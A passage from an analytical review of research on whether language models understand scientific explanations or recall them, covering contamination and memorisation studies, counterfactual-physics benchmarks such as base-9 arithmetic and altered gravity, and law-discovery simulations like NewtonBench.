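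Measuring memorisation by retraining is far too expensive for commercial models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, retrained a small model 50 times to measure memorisation of 50 short passages. Their cheaper alternative compares how probable a continuation is after its own opening with how probable it is after random openings. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because the name is a common placeholder. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that earlier methods would label memorised were common text of this kind.

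Both measures deliberately exclude stock phrases, which makes them poorly suited to testing understanding. If ten thousand web pages attribute a pendulum's slowing to "air resistance and friction", removing one page from the training data changes almost nothing, so the memorisation score for that page is about zero. Yet a model that merely repeats the phrase fits the retrieval view. To test that view, researchers would have to remove every wording of the explanation from the training data and see whether the model could still produce it.

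### Searching the training text

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of the Olmo 3 model's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that teach a model enough to solve a test question even if the wording is different.

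Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo, a language model, for semantic duplicates of test questions, meaning questions that are equivalent even if worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Developers try to filter test questions out of their data, mostly by looking for matching text, but no filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic test, though Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

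The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise in programming courses. By the same definition, most questions in a school physics exam have semantic duplicates in the pupils' homework.

More worryingly, training on such duplicates can also raise scores on questions the model hasn't seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a separate test of detective stories. When they mixed in duplicates at roughly the rate they had found in real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. They call this improvement within a single benchmark "shallow generalisation".

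The comparison with detective stories is weak, however, because that test may have been too hard to show any improvement. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%. A more basic problem is that searching the training data can show that a model could have recalled an answer, but not whether it did.

### New questions and reworded ones

Examiners can rule out verbatim recall without seeing the training text by writing their questions after it was collected. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites research that found GPT-3 series models scored about 20 points higher on older benchmarks than on newer ones because they had learned the form of the older tasks. A new question about pendulum clocks may still be a near copy of an old one. Research problems are less likely to have near copies, and the best models now solve many of them. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest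 math test yet*, reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level mathematics problems. The unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved, is an extreme case because no text contained a solution for the model to recall.

Another approach is to change the names and numbers in a familiar question. In 2024 some of the Apple researchers who wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* did this to school mathematics problems in a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic, and the models of the time usually did worse when only the numbers changed. Fodor reports a much larger drop in physics, where GPT-4 answered 65% of a benchmark's fixed public questions correctly but only 26% of its newly generated ones. He attributes the drop to contamination, but this follows only if the two sets were equally hard, which he does not show.

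Current models handle rewording much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions in groups of four, each made up of an original and three variants that change such things as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. The top 12 models were about equally consistent on originals and variants, differing by at most 4.5 points. This is evidence that the models tolerate rewording, but because the originals were also new, it doesn't show how the models would do on reworded versions of questions they had memorised.

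Some of the errors look like memorisation. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers, but only some of the questions had a well-known version that the model could have recalled.

Rewording a question cannot distinguish a recalled method from general competence, because the method works equally well with new names and numbers. To tell them apart, an examiner has to change something the method depends on, as in the jar of mercury question, or set the question in a world with different laws of physics.

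### Making models memorise

Researchers can also control what a model memorises. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same text, but gave one model in each pair extra passages, including questions from standard tests. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models memorised a passage better the more often it appeared relative to the size of the training text, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training. One copy of an exam question among trillions of tokens is therefore less of a concern than a question that appears on thousands of websites, as many textbook questions do.

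Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied the pressure to memorise instead. They trained models on a mixture of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss rewards more confident predictions of the training text, so raising α makes the model memorise more. For each of five tests, the training data included 50 questions with their answers, and another 950 questions were held back. As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the included questions rose by roughly 3 to 38 points, depending on the model and the test, while accuracy on the held-back questions barely changed. If half of a test had leaked, its overall score could rise by up to 19 points without improvement on new questions.

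In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy on unseen questions rose. A likely reason is that they trained their models on worked solutions, written by Claude Opus 4.5, from which a model can learn a method. Zhang and Emami trained theirs only on questions and answers. If this explanation is right, part of what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation is learning a method that works for only one kind of problem.

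Memorising an answer does not stop a model from also working it out. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers but gave it wrong answers to 5% of the sums. For example, they might give 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, instead of 5485. The network first learned to add, and at that stage it correctly answered even the sums it had been given wrong answers for. It then memorised the wrong answers.

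Even so, the network continued to compute the right answers. Halfway through its four layers, the correct first digit could be read off for about half of these sums, and the memorised digit for only about a tenth, Du and colleagues found. The memorised digit took over in the later layers. An examiner who saw only the answer 7143 would conclude that the network couldn't do this sum. These networks are tiny, but they show that evidence of memorisation is not by itself evidence that a model can't reason.

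### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also ask which training documents made a particular answer more likely. The direct method would be to remove each document and retrain the model, which is impossible at this scale. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with a formula called an influence function:

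influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, and ∇f describes how f changes as the weights change. L(x) is the loss on the document, ∇L(x) is its gradient, and H describes how the overall loss curves. Together, ∇L(x) and H give an estimate of how the document shifted the weights. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. An influence of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

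Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million documents sampled from their pretraining text. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

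The documents that most influenced the models' answers to the slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula. For the larger model, such documents were among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures they had learned rather than retrieving answers.

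The researchers acknowledge that their 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text, so the models might still have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for sums as simple as 7 − 4, because answers to many of the arithmetic steps were in the sample and had little influence. This seems right for simple arithmetic, but the conclusion is less certain to extend to scientific explanations, which the study did not include.

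Whether relying on procedures counts for or against understanding depends on what one expects. The finding is evidence against the simplest form of the retrieval view, because EQUATION can apply a method to new numbers and LOOK-UP cannot. A defender of that view can reply that the models retrieved the method instead of the answer, but students also learn about slopes from worked examples. The finding is also some evidence for understanding, at least on the ability view.

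It does not show that the models knew why the method works or when it fails. One of the influential documents was code that treats vertical lines separately, because the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) would divide by zero for them. A good follow-up would be to ask the models why a vertical line has no slope.

### Knowing a fact and thinking of it

A model can fail a scientific question because it lacks either the facts or the methods needed to answer it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to separate these causes by supplying the facts. They had DeepSeek-R1 extract general scientific statements from its working on each question, leaving out the answer and any details of the question. They then gave these statements to two small models along with the question.

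On GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B from 35% to 47% and Llama-3.1-8B from 28% to 44%. Versions of the two models with extra training in reasoning, but without the statements, reached at most 42% and 39%. With both the training and the statements, the best versions reached about 55%.

This may overstate how much knowledge the small models lacked, because choosing the relevant facts is part of solving a problem. Someone told that steel expands when heated and that longer pendulums swing more slowly has most of the explanation of why the clock loses time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the statements may help by narrowing the search, even if they give the model no new information.

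Another of their experiments suggests that this does happen. Training the small models on mathematics alone also improved their science scores. When they quizzed Qwen on the facts that the mathematically trained version had used in its working on another test, MMLU-Pro, the original version got 82.5% right and the trained version 81.5%. Yet the original version scored 64% on MMLU-Pro when given these facts, compared with 59% when given the facts from its own working. It had memorised most of the facts but failed to recall them when it needed them, so a model can get a science question wrong even when it has memorised the relevant facts.

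### When a test hides competence

Contamination makes a model look more competent than it is, but test conditions can have the opposite effect. Fodor cites a study in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 points. Kelly and colleagues ran a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with different amounts of reasoning before it answered. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, it got every attempt at a group of questions right 97.5% of the time at the high setting and 55.1% at the low one, so testing it only at the low setting would have badly underestimated it.

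*Humanity's First Exam* mainly measures this kind of consistency. Each model answered each question six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that four attempts drawn at random from the six would all be correct. If five of the six are correct, this is

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3

The score for a group is the product of these probabilities for its four questions. If a model answers three of the questions correctly on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six, it is right on 23 of 24 attempts (96%), but its score for the group is 33%.

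The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but on average they answered only 86% of questions correctly on all 16 attempts. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 attempts right on only 61% of questions (0.97¹⁶), so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Getting a question right sometimes suggests that a model has the ability but uses it unreliably, while getting it wrong every time suggests that the model lacks something the question requires.

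Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since the best ones got at least one attempt right in nearly every group. That standard is very lenient. Even the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, met it for 98.8% of groups, although it got only 69% of single attempts right.

The exam also measures how well models read images more than how well they understand explanations. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects, and a model that miscounts the keys on a ring may still understand how a pendulum works. The questions are harder than usual for models because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong.

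The researchers did not test whether people would be consistent either. People answered each original question once and were right 91% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people could solve. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five. The reviewer attributed all of these mistakes to human error rather than to flaws in the questions, and nobody would conclude from them that the people could not count or read.

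### Students memorise too

People also learn science partly by memorising. A physicist who explains why a pendulum clock runs slow in summer probably remembers that the pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length, and she would not understand clocks any better if she derived this each time. Human test scores can also be contaminated. Fodor notes that coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores less predictive of their performance on other tasks.

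*Adapting Public Exams for Introductory Physics* (2026) describes exams in which students see some of the questions in advance with part of the content hidden. In one biology question, the hidden part is a molecule that appears only in the exam. Students can't simply memorise the answer, and preparing for every molecule that might appear would take some understanding. An examiner who assumes that a model has already seen the clock question could similarly keep secret what she will attach to the pendulum.

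## Whether models can reason from premises that contradict known science

An examiner can also change the physics that governs the clock. Suppose a pendulum's period were proportional to its length rather than to the square root of its length. Ten degrees of warming would still lengthen the steel rod by 120 parts in a million, but the period would now grow by the same proportion, so the clock would lose 10.4 seconds a day instead of 5.2. A model that recalls the usual problem will still answer 5.2.

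Researchers call questions with premises that contradict known science counterfactual tasks. A false premise lets them tell reasoning from remembering, because nearly all of a model's training text describes the real world. Woodward's what-if questions mostly change a condition and keep the laws of nature, while many counterfactual tasks change the laws.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

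The best-known version of the test is in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023). They took 11 tasks that models of the time did well and changed one rule in each, so that the same general procedure led to different answers. They argued that a model that has learned the procedure should do about as well on the changed tasks as on the originals.

In one task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 35 + 47 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, because 5 + 7 is one nine with three left over. In another, models worked out what a program would print in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. The item at position 4 in "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy.

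A model might fail these tasks only because it ignored the new rule. To check, Wu and colleagues also gave each model an easier question under the same instructions, such as which whole number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right. But when it reasoned step by step, its accuracy at addition was 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Its accuracy on the programs fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy, although it passed 90.9% of the easy ThonPy checks. So GPT-4 usually recognized the new rule but often failed to apply it to the harder tasks.

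GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%). This looks like an effect of memory, because programmers use bases 8 and 16, so training data contains much more about them. Similarity to base 10 would not explain why GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 9, since 9 is closer to 10. But random guessing would get almost no sums right in base 9, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% when it was given 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which seems right.

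Results on later models are harder to interpret. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the number-base sums and ten other sets of problems. They split each problem into four stages: finding the relevant variables, drawing the causal graph (which variable affects which), spotting what the premise changes, and working out what follows. At each stage, they gave the model the correct results of the earlier stages. Models were good at spotting the change and worse at working out its consequences. On the number-base problems, GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 for the final outcome, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4 and Llama 4 Scout 52.4.

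These are F1 scores, which reflect both how much of the right answer a model gives and how little it adds beyond that, so they aren't comparable to GPT-4's 38.6%. The answer key also looks too strict in places. In one problem, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected intermediate cause is dehydration. Yang and colleagues treat "overexertion" as a mistake, though many doctors would accept it.

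### Causes with made-up names

GPT-4's trouble with base 9 may have arisen because its knowledge of base 10 biased its answers toward base 10, or because it was bad at following any unfamiliar chain of steps. Questions about invented things can help separate these explanations, because a model has no prior knowledge of such things to fall back on.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions that use nonsense names like "Ziklo". In the simplest type, a model reads about a chain of events in which each causes the next, and has to work out whether the last would have happened without the first. Harder types remove two causes at once, remove one cause in an already hypothetical situation, add an observed fact, or include a common cause of two events. Each question involves five to nine events, and half of the correct answers are "yes".

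Most models from 2024 did no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. A prompt that guided GPT-4o through drawing the causal graph raised its score to 75.8%. Under that prompt, 86% of the errors came after the model had set out the causal relations correctly. Models this weak at inference would struggle to reason about a world with altered laws even if their knowledge of the real laws didn't interfere, so their failures there are poor evidence that they are reciting known science.

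Newer models do much better. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report CounterBench scores from 76.7% for Qwen3-Max to 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the wording. In many questions, two events "together cause" a third, which most readers would take to mean that both are necessary, but it could also mean that each contributes.

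Transformers can learn to work out what would have happened under different conditions, at least in numerical examples. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on such examples. Suppose a student's mark is twice her hours of study plus an amount specific to her. If she studied for three hours and got 7, that amount is 1, so with five hours she would have got 11. Someone who knew only the general rule would say 10. The network had to estimate the rule from other examples, work out the student's specific amount, and use it in the hypothetical case. A 12-layer transformer did this almost as accurately as possible, while a version without attention did no better than always giving the average. These networks were trained only on this task, so the result doesn't show that commercial models reason this way.

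### When stored knowledge wins

Wu and colleagues measured the influence of real-world knowledge more directly. In one of their 11 tasks, they took logic problems whose premises mostly agreed with common sense and rewrote the premises so that they no longer did. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%, even though whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. Even on the original problems, models were right more often when more of the premises were true, and when the conclusion was either true and followed from the premises or false and didn't follow. The drop may understate the effect, because a model can change a replaced word back, such as "headphones" to "dogs", and solve the familiar problem.

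A task with compass directions produced a larger gap. GPT-4 placed objects on a map correctly 98% of the time, but only 9% of the time when the researchers rotated the map's axes by 180 degrees. It could still state the new directions every time.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, gave 21 models short videos with one fact about an object, such as its size, and asked for another quantity in real units. If a car is 100 pixels long in the video and its stated length is 4 metres, each pixel stands for 4 centimetres, so a car that moves 250 pixels in a second is travelling at 10 metres per second. If the stated length is 40 metres instead, the correct answer is 100 metres per second, but a model relying on its stored knowledge of cars would still answer about 10. Li and colleagues conclude that models such as ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rely heavily on stored knowledge of the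 world and make little use of the video and the stated fact.

Outside an exam, it can be sensible to set aside an implausible premise and answer from real-world facts. A person who read that a car was 40 metres long, for example, would suspect a misprint. Doing this therefore counts against a model's reasoning only if the question made it clear that the premise was deliberate.

### Gravity that falls with the cube of distance

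A changed law of physics is a harder premise to reason from, because it affects everything that depends on the law. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, but the Sun's pull on the Earth at this moment were unchanged. The pull on a planet of the same mass twice as far away would then be an eighth as strong, instead of a quarter. A model can get this right just by substituting the new exponent into the formula.

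The length of a planet's year takes one more step. To hold a planet on a circle, gravity must supply an acceleration of v²/r, so with k as a constant for the Sun's strength,

v²/r = k/r³

v = √k / r

T = 2πr / v = 2πr² / √k

The length of a planet's year is therefore proportional to the square of its distance from the Sun. A planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take 16 years to complete an orbit. A model that recalls Kepler's third law, which says the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, will give 8 years.

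The two kinds of answer differ on whether the Earth would stay in orbit. It would not, but a model that is reciting might give the plausible answer that gravity would weaken faster with distance, so the outer planets would drift into wider, slower orbits while the Earth's orbit would barely change. When a planet moves inwards it speeds up, and the pull needed to hold it on a circle grows as 1/r³. Real gravity grows only as 1/r², which is too little to hold the planet in, so it swings back out. Under the new law gravity also grows as 1/r³, and nothing turns the planet back. If the law changed in early July, when the Earth is farthest from the Sun, the Earth would spiral into the Sun in about fifteen months. If it changed in early January, when the Earth is nearest, the Earth would spiral away and never return.

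A model could answer even this question from memory, because Newton worked out orbits under an inverse-cube law, and physicists have since used the result to argue that planets could not orbit stably in a space with four dimensions. An examiner could therefore ask about an exponent that few people have written about, such as 2.6. For an exponent n, the length of a planet's year is proportional to r^((n+1)/2), so the distant planet would take about 12.1 years. Orbits are stable for any exponent below 3, so the Earth would remain in orbit, though its path would no longer close on itself. A model that repeated the memorised inverse-cube answer would give 16 years and predict a spiral.

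The question also has to specify what stays the same. If the Sun's pull on Mercury stayed the same instead of its pull on the Earth, the Sun would pull on the Earth more weakly than it does now, and the Earth would fly off regardless of the month.

### Physics described in everyday language

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* describes three worlds. In the simplest, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops when the push ends, and a falling object covers twice the distance in twice the time, instead of four times the distance. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is up. In the third, the invented world with one law of decay mentioned earlier, every directly measurable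 quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit.

The models were not shown these laws and had to infer them from 10 to 12 observations written in plain language. They worked in four stages: finding rules that explain the observations, rewriting the rules so that someone else could use them, predicting new cases, and checking their own work for mistakes. Each stage began in a new session that contained only the text of earlier answers. In the first stage, the models also had to avoid a list of words from modern physics, such as "inertia" and "energy". The test therefore covers finding a law from written observations, though not from experiments, as well as reasoning from it.

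Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. To pass, a model had to get through the first three stages, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to form an orderly system without repetition.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
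| Universal decay | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The totals understate how well the models did at physics. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the content right on all five attempts, but three of them failed because its rules were untidy. If only content counted, 9 of the 15 attempts would have passed. All 45 numerical predictions in the first world were also correct, and none reverted to real physics. This is strong evidence that models can do more than recite, because almost every textbook would have led them to different numbers.

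Gemini's failures look more like recitation. On four of its five attempts in the first world, it treated the observations as ordinary Newtonian mechanics. In Aristotle's world, models reintroduced modern ideas using different words. On one attempt, Claude described some bodies as "denser" in its rules. On another, it predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a vacuum, which Aristotle thought could not exist.

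Some of these judgements are harsh. Claude wrote in one answer, "I will not silently import a standard-physics answer", and gave the example of a feather falling like an iron ball. The study counts this as a leak of modern physics because, under its rules, naming an idea to reject it still counts as using it. But a physicist who said the same thing would be showing that she understood the premise.

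In the world of universal decay, none of the 60 numerical predictions had a quantity changing in the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Models typically applied the 1% per second decay to energy and calculated everything else from that. For example, a spring that starts with a swing of 20 centimetres should have a swing of 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7.3 centimetres, after 100 seconds. But a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy shrinks by 1% per second, the swing is still about 12.1 centimetres. This is the clearest case of stored physics overriding a rule that the model had already stated. The design of the invented world is partly responsible, because ordinary mechanics otherwise holds there, and in ordinary mechanics a spring's swing and its energy can't both shrink at the same rate. Still, one of the observations shows the swing itself shrinking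 from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds, which works out at 1% per second.

In each world, when a model reviewed its own attempt and the attempt contained an error of content, it reported no error at least two-thirds of the time. The two judge models were also unreliable. When they disagreed, a human auditor sided with the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 cases about Aristotle's world but in only 2 of 12 about the first world. With five attempts per model, the differences between models mean little.

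### WhatIfBench

Many questions about altered worlds have no single right answer, so an examiner has to judge the explanation. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench for this purpose. They collected 611 what-if questions from sites such as *xkcd What If*, Quora and a forum for alternative history, and kept 220, of which 113 concern science and technology, 79 history and society, and 28 both. Not all the premises contradict known science. For example, one is that smartphones never became widespread.

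GPT-5.4 turns each answer into a graph. It splits the text into separate claims and draws arrows between them, labelled with relations such as "cause" or "contrast". It then checks each causal arrow and decides whether the answer explicitly supports it. It also marks the whole answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. These steps give two scores:

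process score = supported causal links / all causal links

rubric score = total marks / (10 × number of criteria)

Suppose an answer contains 20 causal links and GPT-5.4 accepts 14 of them, giving a process score of 70%. If the answer also receives 7, 6, 5, 8 and 4 out of 10 on five criteria, its rubric score is 30/50, or 60%. Its final score is the average of the two, 65%.

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
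|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

All six models scored higher on science than on history. GPT-5.5's process score was 72.8 for science and 57.4 for history, while its rubric scores differed by only two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that scientific mechanisms are easier to follow because they are more stable. But when they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt that led it through causal reasoning, its process score fell to 64.0 for science and rose to 68.3 for history, so the gap seems to depend at least partly on how the model lays out its answer.

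Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault in every model was a causal gap, where the answer states a consequence without the steps that lead to it. This occurred in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Weak answers also often contained chains of reasoning that didn't connect. Straying from the premise, the fault expected of a model that recites what it has learned, occurred in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, 30% of Claude's and up to 39% of the other models'. So when GPT-5.5, the best model, gave a weak answer, it mostly kept to the premise but didn't fully work out what followed from it.

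When an answer on WhatIfBench is marked as missing a causal step, the model may have reasoned through that step without writing it down. The judge must reject a link that the answer only implies, even if any reader would supply it, and the models were told to answer "carefully and directly" but not that every step had to be explicit. Parser errors may also explain some of the missing marks, since people who checked the parser's graphs found that 8% to 11% of the arrows were invalid.

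More importantly, the process score doesn't measure whether the links are true. An answer that says the planets would settle into wider, stable orbits because gravity fell with the cube of distance would get credit for stating a clear causal link, even though the link is false. The rubric could catch the mistake only if the question's criteria covered it and GPT-5.4 knew the physics. A high score shows that an explanation is coherent and covers the expected points, which can also be true of a wrong explanation.

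Any bias GPT-5.4 had towards GPT-5.5 as a grader made little difference to the results. When Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5, the six models came out in the same order and no final score moved by more than 1.6 points. GPT-5.5 rose slightly to 65.06, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell slightly to 58.90.

### Whether people would do better

People also find it hard to reason from premises they know to be false. Many reject valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, and few could add quickly in base 9. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people may do worse under time pressure but can still adapt if they have enough time. This is plausible, but they did not test it. WhatIfBench and the test with three worlds have no human scores for comparison either, so a final score of 65 or a pass rate of 6 in 15 can't show that models are worse at this than people are.

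A comparison with humans would also depend on who took part. Many beginners in physics believe that steady motion needs a steady push, which is true in the world where force equals mass times velocity. These beginners might find that world's rules more quickly than a physicist, who has to set aside what she knows.

If we allow people extra time before judging their competence, we should allow models something similar. GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% after 16 examples, which suggests that it could do much better than its first score implied. It still did worse than in base 10, where it scored 99.9% with the same number of examples. Some of that gap may be because base 9 sums are slightly harder, since their answers have more digits on average.

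One objection is that the failures come from the prompt. The easy check questions in the same experiment rule out the simplest version, that the model never took in the premise, but a better prompt might still have helped it use the premise. Better prompts often did help older models. Chen and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on CounterBench from 68% to about 90% by making it set out the facts, apply the change, work through the consequences one at a time and review the result. On WhatIfBench, the same method raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.4 points, and the best prompt raised it by 2.6. Poor prompting therefore explains much of what the models of 2024 got wrong on formal questions, but few of the points GPT-5.5 loses on open ones.

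Listing the steps in the prompt also makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to choose them. Gemini 1.5 Flash could carry out each step when told to, but it did not reliably choose those steps on its own. Suppose a student can work out the effects of inverse-cube gravity only when her teacher tells her to check the force, then the period, then the stability of the orbit. She understands orbits less well than a student who thinks of checking the stability herself.

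## Whether models can discover and explain what was not known before

In most of the altered worlds described so far, the examiner told the model what had changed or gave it the observations. A scientist studying something new has to decide what to measure, and nobody yet knows the law she is looking for. A model that finds a law that nobody had written down, or proves an unproved result, can't have recalled the whole answer. Researchers can test whether a model can do this by hiding an invented law in a simulation, and since 2026 they can also examine open problems that models have solved.

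### Known laws in a different form

Tianshi Zheng and colleagues built NewtonBench from familiar laws in 12 areas of physics, including gravity, refraction, radioactive decay and the speed of sound. They changed the form of each law, for example by giving gravity a different exponent:

F = G m₁m₂ / r² becomes F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5

G is in m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², but G′ has to be in m^2.5 kg⁻¹ s⁻² for the right-hand side of the altered law to remain a force. The altered law could therefore hold in some universe, and a model can't detect the change by checking units.

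The model runs experiments to find the law. It might choose two masses and a distance, and the simulation returns the force. Doubling the distance would cut real gravity to 25% of its original strength but the altered force to only about 35%, so two well-chosen measurements can tell these laws apart. Other tasks alter a law more heavily, or place it inside a larger system so that the model can't measure the force directly. There are 324 tasks, 27 in each area. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models Zheng's group tested solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and that even slight noise in the measurements halved their performance.

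The newest scores come from November 2026 and cover three smaller models. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran each model in a simple loop of reasoning and experiments, and again with a program called EpiCompass. The program records the model's hypotheses and which observations support or contradict each one, and makes the model review the record before it submits an answer. The table shows how often the models found the right form of the law.

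| Model | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks | All tasks with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 3.7% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7% | 7.4% | 37.7% | 53.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 94.4% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |

The record helped partly because the models had been ignoring their own results. Without EpiCompass, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognised that the evidence contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis in 15.7% of runs. With EpiCompass, it did so in 9.5%.

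A law can also predict well without being the right one. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, ran 576 NewtonBench trials on two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. When a planning program chose GPT-4.1's measurements and supplied some automatic analysis, the average error of its laws fell from 0.626 to 0.149 on a logarithmic scale. For large quantities, that means being off by a factor of roughly 1.2 instead of 1.9. But the share of laws it recovered rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%. The error measure also ignores signs, so a law under which like charges attract could score as well as one under which they repel. Two submissions got low error scores despite predicting the wrong sign for some inputs.

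### Worlds with stranger laws

A model still has a good idea of what to look for when only an exponent has been changed. For DiscoverPhysics, published in May 2026, Wiemann and colleagues wrote 22 worlds meant to make the model first work out what kind of law it was dealing with. In one, the force between particles periodically reverses. Another contains invisible matter, and a third has an extra dimension that the model can't see.

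The model chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles, and the simulation returns their positions at later times with a little noise added. After at most 16 rounds, the model submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The model passes if the program's error is below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' paths and the explanation scores at least 9 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation against a rubric that the researchers wrote for that world.

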